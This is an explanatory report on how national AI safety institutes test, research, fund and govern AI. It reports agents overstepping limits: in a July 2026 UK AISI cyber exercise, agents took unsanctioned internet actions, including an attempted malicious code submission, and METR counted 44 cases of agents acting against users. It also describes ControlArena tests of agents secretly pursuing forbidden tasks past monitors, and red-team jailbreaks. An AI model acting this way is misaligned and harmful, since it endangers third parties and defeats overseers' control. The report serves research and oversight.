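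A deployer needs to test its own application because the developer's results for the model do not carry over to it. Suppose Larch answers correctly 98% of the time when it has the right document, and the retailer's search finds the right document 90% of the time. If a wrong document always leads to a wrong answer, customers get a correct answer about 88% of the time, even though the developer could honestly advertise 98%. Improving Larch further would barely help, so the retailer should work on its search instead.

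### Common reports for developers and small firms

Japan has also tried to get developers to describe their practices in a common form. It held the G7 presidency in 2023, when the group began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a shared questionnaire about how they follow the code. The questionnaire covers risk assessment, security, transparency, incident management and other subjects.

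Participation is voluntary and has grown slowly. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 20 participating organisations by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026. Later that month, version 2.0 introduced multiple-choice questions to attract smaller firms. Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare than written ones, but a buyer learns much less from "yes, we test before release" than from a description of the test, and would still have to ask suppliers for details before choosing between them.

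Canada's government has used the same process to produce a toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that want to adopt AI. This seems a sensible use of a code written for large developers, since a company with 20 employees will not draft its own. Australia's signals directorate led the joint guidance of May 2026 on agents, which is also for organisations that adopt them.

The European Union's AI Office, which has about 60 staff, is part of the European Commission. Unlike Japan, whose advice developers can ignore, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and restrict its sale, so a developer that disagrees with it may need legal help.

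### Testing the same model in several countries

Government institutes from several countries first met as a network in November 2024. In San Diego in December 2025, they agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done with their own names.

The network's practical work has mostly been joint tests, in which institutes examine the same kind of system and compare their methods. At a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, it published the results of the second test, on how to evaluate language models in different languages, and the third, on agents.

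Language is a serious problem for a country that imports its models. Larch's developer may have tested its refusals mostly in English, but the bakery's suppliers write in Japanese. Somebody has to translate the test and also grade the answers. Suppose Larch refuses 90% of harmful requests in both languages, but an automated grader mistakes one Japanese refusal in ten for compliance. The measured rate in Japanese falls to 81%, and the institute reports a weakness that Larch does not have. Mistaking compliance for refusal would be worse, because it would hide a real weakness. People who speak the language need to check a sample of the grades before anyone compares results between countries.

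Testers have more ways to reach different results when they evaluate agents. One institute may let an agent take 50 steps and another 200, or one may give it a better search tool. UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 showed that two institutes could publish opposite results about the same model if they used different token limits. Institutes running a joint exercise therefore have to agree on the tools, the step and token limits, the number of runs and the rule for success before they can learn much about the agent.

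The network's members have taken longer to produce shared advice than to run shared tests. At their meeting in India in February 2026, they released a document on consensus and open questions in evaluation. They agreed, among other things, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, which is correct but modest after more than a year of work. The network's best-practice document of July 2026 did not cover agents or safeguard testing, although the reports on its agent exercise had come out a year earlier.

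### How far guidance can be common

Technical methods already transfer well between countries. A log of every tool an agent used, for example, is equally helpful in any of them. The Japanese institute built its evaluation guide partly from American, British and Singaporean documents. It designed AI-IRS as an extension of NIST's incident-response guide, and NIST then listed the Japanese document among the existing resources at its workshop in May. International standards bodies are working on red-teaming and on how to assess whether AI systems conform to a standard.

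Countries are less likely to agree on which harms matter. A Japanese evaluator who follows the national guide will check a recruitment assistant for unfair treatment of women, while UK AISI would have little reason to examine the assistant. This difference comes from what each government asked its institute to do, so better science will not settle it. An international document could list the harms each institute tests for, but an institute with 30 staff would still have to choose which to test first.

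Differences in legal powers also make it hard for one text to serve every company well. A company that will be fined for telling victims late wants to know exactly when the notification period begins, whereas a company reading voluntary advice may prefer a broad principle.

Countries could share terms, log formats and test set-ups, and each add its own harms, languages and deadlines. A manufacturer with plants in three countries could then keep one set of records and a separate contact list for each country. The Japanese institute is developing a standard way to compare guides item by item, which would show the manufacturer where one country asks for something the others do not.

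The institute also proposes a common protocol for containing incidents and an early-warning network for sharing signs of trouble. If a doctored report misled one firm's agent, other firms could block the report by the next day. Members would share only what is necessary, restrict who sees it, and agree in advance how to correct a false alarm. The network would also need AI developers, because they can see patterns across thousands of customers. Most of these developers are abroad, and Japan's law doesn't let the government penalise them for refusing to join. The government has to persuade them, as it persuaded Anthropic to sign a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025.

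## What a national research programme must study and what it needs to run

A national research programme should test the assumptions behind safety guidance, so its agenda follows from that guidance. When an institute tells developers to check accounts, filter requests or test a model before release, it assumes that these measures work. Account checks, for example, protect hospitals only if most criminals can neither pass them nor find equal help elsewhere. Otherwise, Larch's developer pays for the checks and the hospitals are no safer.

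| Instruction to developers | Question behind it | A study that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a capability threshold in advance | Which ability makes the harm likely? | Divide a hospital attack into steps and measure how much Larch helps at each |
| Test the model before release | Does the result predict what happens in use? | Forecast failure rates from the tests, then compare them with customers' logs |
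| Filter requests and check accounts | How much does this slow a determined user? | Pay people of different skill to get past the safeguards, and record their hours and costs |
| Confine and monitor agents | Would the controls hold against an agent that tried to evade them? | Give an agent a secret second task and count how often the monitor notices |
| Report incidents | How often do incidents occur, and in how many tasks? | Search the same logs in two independent ways |
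| Release only systems that keep to their instructions | What kind of training produces such a system? | Train several versions differently and compare them in situations that none met in training |

### Threats, tests and safeguards

To choose a threshold, researchers have to find the step at which attackers are most likely to fail. Suppose an attack on a hospital has five steps, and an unskilled gang has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 20% chance of completing the fifth. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 13% of the time. If Larch made one of the easy steps certain, that would rise to only 15%. If it raised the gang's chance at the hard step to 60%, the attack would succeed 39% of the time. The threshold should therefore be based on how much Larch helps with the hard step.

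AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes how the institute looks for such steps in cyber-attacks. AISI works out harmful scenarios with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists the skills a model would need in each, and estimates how expert a person must be to draw those skills out. For systems that act on their own, it borrows *fault tree analysis* from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Governments have an advantage in this work because, as AISI pointed out in 2024, state testers can build national security information into their evaluations.

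It is harder to establish whether a test predicts real behaviour. A success proves a model has at least that much ability, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to another setting. In one set of tests, UK AISI sends models requests for help with crimes, and a second model sorts the replies into refusals, substantial answers and unsubstantial ones. A substantial answer means the model complied, but a fraudster who followed it might still fail. The institute acknowledges that these tests measure only whether models comply, and that they use only single text questions.

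Comparing models' test results with their behaviour in later use would help researchers judge the tests, but the comparison would cover only released models. Developers hold back models that do badly in testing, so customers' logs contain no record of how those models would have behaved. Researchers could partly get round this by comparing models that passed narrowly with models that passed easily.

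The time experts take to defeat a safeguard is a poor guide to how long an ordinary criminal would need. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, May 2026) reported that UK AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But that team includes some of the most practised attackers anywhere, so the institute planned studies of how people's background, training and teamwork affect their success.

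A study of safeguards should also measure the inconvenience to legitimate users. Suppose one filter delays a criminal by 20 hours and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 requests from nurses, while another delays the criminal by 30 hours and blocks 1 in 50. If nurses send 100,000 requests a day, the second filter wrongly blocks 2,000 of them instead of 100, yet it would look better in a study that recorded only the attackers' hours.

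Open-weight models need separate research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but UK AISI's October study of biological models suggests that further training may undo even this.

### Agents, incidents and training

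UK AISI built ControlArena to test controls on agents in simulated workplaces modelled on AI developers' own. An agent does a legitimate job while secretly attempting something forbidden, and researchers check whether the controls catch it. The institute planned to focus on four secret tasks: copying out model weights, stealing passwords and keys, running an unauthorised copy of a model, and sabotaging safety research.

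A developer could use a ControlArena result in a safety case only if three further claims held: the testers brought out the agent's full ability to evade the controls, the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test to real use. The second claim is doubtful when the test uses a language model in place of the human reviewer, as much earlier research did. The institute wants experiments with real reviewers, who get tired and have other work to do.

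Research on incidents starts with counting them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To turn that count into a rate, researchers need to know how many tasks the agents did. Forty-four cases would be much more alarming in 100,000 tasks than in 100 million.

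Researchers also have to estimate how many incidents they missed. Suppose an automated scan finds 60 incidents, a team of people finds 40 in the same logs, and 24 are on both lists. The scan caught 24 of the 40 that the team found, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, the total is about 100. The two searches together found 76, so both missed about 24. The number missed is higher if both tend to overlook the same kind of incident, such as one that the agent concealed well.

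METR also wants independent investigators to find out why the worst incidents happened, and to let them run the models involved and analyse their training data. Britain's October 2026 Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Training is the least settled question. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that nobody has a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable systems from getting round their safeguards and causing harm. Its first work on the problem focuses on honesty, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults.

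One method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which gives each a reason to expose the other's errors. Its known weakness is that a dishonest debater can quickly build a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. If a one-step argument takes one second to refute and each extra step doubles the time, a 21-step argument takes about 12 days. The institute hopes to prove that a system will be honest once its training has settled on a stable result, and to show by experiment that real training reaches such a result.

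### What the published agendas share and leave out

Governments and researchers have already published agendas that cover most of these questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) resulted from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It groups the research into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. UK AISI's agenda covers the same areas, with more detail on particular threats.

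This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consensus drew on earlier agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also aimed to identify points of broad agreement, so it was less likely to include questions that divided the experts.

Canada's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research back the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on the last question in the table, how to make AI behave as its designers intend. The fund started with over £15 million in July 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

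The British agenda of 2025 has no separate line of research on how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. Its closest plans are to analyse criminals' requests and to track how organisations adopt AI. After a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, Bengio and colleagues added *societal resilience* as a fourth area, which includes monitoring AI in use and responding to incidents. They also list shared incident reporting as a need in every policy area they discuss.

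Another omission is research on why developers fail to use existing methods. Bengio and colleagues believe these methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If they are right, finding out what stops developers from adopting a known safeguard may protect more people than inventing a new one. Yet their consensus excludes policy research, so it does not cover most of that question. UK AISI, however, plans to study what would make protections against cyber misuse practical for the organisations that have to adopt them.

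### Staff, computing power and independence

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded programme with published figures. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government had promised the institute another £120 million, almost two years of its current budget.

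The American centre was due to receive about $10 million (roughly £7.5 million) in 2026. Japan's institute has about 30 staff. The British team was once that small. The department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and AISI had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

Funding for salaries explains only part of the institute's growth, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than the private sector. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Early access to powerful models and the chance to get their faults fixed probably attract such people. An institute that loses this access may lose staff as well as findings.

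Computing costs rise quickly with the number of tests. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168. At that price, an institute that gave ten models 50 tasks each and repeated every task 100 times would spend $8.4 million, most of the American centre's annual budget. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. If 40 of the 50 tasks needed only 20 runs each, the cost would fall to about $3 million.

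A research programme's independence depends partly on who funds it. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is contributing £165 million. The credits cost the companies less than their list price and let scientists use models that the initiative could not otherwise afford. But the initiative's laboratory will also look for risks from increasingly powerful AI systems, so it may have to criticise its donors. It should at least publish the terms of the gift and keep enough money of its own to finish a study if the credits stop.

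An institute can also be too involved in its own work to judge it independently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models, because their contracts restrict outside work and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

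A research programme has a conflict of interest when it tests its own guidance, because a finding that the advice does not work would embarrass it. UK AISI has a team whose job is to challenge the institute's measurements, but that team still works for the institute's managers. An outside group should repeat the most important studies.

### What to publish

Developers can train models on the answers to published test questions, and criminals can use a working attack once it is published. But if testers publish nothing, nobody outside can find their mistakes. UK AISI leaves its work on dangerous science out of its public agenda and admits it cannot disclose all its methods.

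Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives arguments for and against keeping the American vetting framework secret. Governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and secrecy gives the public little reason to trust the tests. But knowledge of a new model's abilities in cyber-attack and defence may be strategically valuable, and a government would want to keep that private anyway.

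The programme can resolve most of this conflict by deciding item by item what to publish. It can publish how it chose and scored the tasks, how many runs it made, what it found and what went wrong. It can withhold the tasks themselves and any working attack, disclose that it has done so, and set a date to review the decision.

The American centre and the private firm Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. They withheld the data from developers so that no model could have seen it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale still published results for about 30 models. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

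### What went wrong in the July 2026 test runs

A public tester runs the same agents as a developer, often with fewer restrictions, so it needs the protections it recommends to others. For example, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which failed because a human maintainer rejected it.

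Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. One bad run may therefore have led to others, which makes the rates hard to interpret.

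The agents worked on isolated machines and used an internet connection that the testers had deliberately opened to let them download tools. They did not break out of the machines. A list of approved addresses might not have helped, because the site that supplies such tools also lets anyone post code and messages. A gateway that allowed downloads but blocked posting would have been more suitable.

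The institute had no monitor watching the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because testers saw no clear need for this instruction with models trained to behave well. A faulty prompt also led some agents to conclude the exercise had no legitimate solution, but others overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

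Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why the institute was running such tests without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The criticism is fair, and the institute concedes that it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. The newsletter also praises the institute for publishing a thorough 35-page technical report within a week. Such disclosure matters because a tester that hid this kind of failure would have little standing to ask developers for their incident reports.

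AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about two months after the incident. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime, so a programme that saves money on security engineers may miss the tests that matter most.

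The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices advise developers to have independent outsiders assess their controls and monitors. The same advice suits public testers, and UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the July incident.

Testers also have to protect their systems from human attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit with public models. In May, other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. An institute that holds unreleased models or working attacks would be a much more attractive target.

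### Security risks only, or wider harms?

Britain's institute began with a wide remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put both safety and security in scope, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* listed a team studying how AI affects individuals and society. The agenda of May 2025, published after the government had ruled out a focus on bias, still included overreliance on AI, emotional attachment to chatbots and job disruption. The institute has since studied whether chatbots misinform voters and how to make models flatter users less.

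The main argument for concentrating on security is that few people can test whether a model would help build a weapon. A government can give those people secret information that no university has, and other public bodies already deal with discrimination, unsafe products and privacy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, although they also want it to take on a new role in supporting Britain's AI testing industry. A narrow remit may also last longer politically, because parties disagree more about bias and free speech than about protecting hospitals from attack.

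Supporters of a wider remit can point to harm that has already happened. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots have been involved in suicides and have sometimes encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. They also describe a large increase in AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. An institute that ignored these harms to prepare for a rare catastrophe would be hard to defend to the families affected. The same technical fault can also contribute to both kinds of harm, since a model that agrees with whatever its user believes may support a delusion in one conversation and an engineer's dangerous plan in another.

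A research institute is not always the right body to tackle a serious harm. On child abuse images, Bengio and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature and say that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A regulator would probably achieve more there than a research institute. For effects on mental health, they want real-world trials with gradual release, which an institute could help design.

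A sensible division would give the institute questions that need new science and access to either unreleased models or secret information. It could study whether an unreleased chatbot makes users emotionally dependent, and leave a recruitment tool's unfair treatment of women to an equality regulator, which can test the product as any customer would. Neither body may take responsibility for some harms, so ministers should assign each harm to one body and fund its work. Britain has done this for at least one subject. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets aside £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry.

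### A country with 30 researchers

Suppose a middle-sized country has 30 researchers, its own language and no frontier developer. Its hospitals and banks use Larch, which a foreign company hosts. UK AISI spends at most £660,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, including grants and other costs. At that rate, the country's programme would need up to £20 million a year.

Britain's institute had tested leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities by the time it was about this size, but developers had agreed to give it access to their models. A country with a smaller market and no frontier company may not get the same access, so it has to choose work that does not require it.

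| Work | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test Larch in the national language and with local hospital and bank software | Do itself | Foreign institutes lack the language, the software and the motive |
| Receive and study incident reports | Do itself | The reports may contain citizens' data and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Retrain open-weight models to see what they could do | Do itself | No developer has to give permission |
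| Test unreleased frontier models | Share | A partner with access can pass on its findings |
| Write testing software | Share | UK AISI gives its tools away |
| Research how to train obedient systems | Share | The results are useful everywhere, and a joint fund can support more approaches |
| Computing power | Buy | Demand rises and falls with each round of tests |
| Specialist attackers and laboratory trials | Buy | The programme needs these skills for only a few weeks a year |

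The country might put ten researchers on local systems and language, six on open-weight models, five on incidents, five on security and computing, and four on checking foreign results. Security and computing may need all five, since UK AISI had no live monitor on its cyber exercise in July despite having far more staff.

Sharing between national institutes has become easier. Several already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. UK AISI also agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings with Australia's institute, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. A small country can offer something in return, such as tests in its language or incident data from its hospitals. It would benefit from becoming the best in the world at one narrow subject, because partners have more reason to share with a country whose results they need.

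The four people who check foreign results can rerun a random sample of tasks instead of repeating them all. If a partner has made an error in 5% of its tasks, a sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty task. The checkers need a version of the model to run, so for an unreleased model they would have to inspect the partner's transcripts or wait until launch.

When the country buys a test, it should ask who else pays the supplier and require a record of the exact set-up, showing which version ran, with what settings, and who approved it. A commentator in SC Media compares this record with the one engineers keep when they change a live system.

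The country will still depend on others for information about the most advanced models. A partner can lose access, as Britain did for 17 days, so the country should have agreements with institutes run by at least two governments. If all of them lose access, its six researchers who study open-weight models can keep working. On cyber tasks, their results would show roughly what closed models could do four to seven months earlier.
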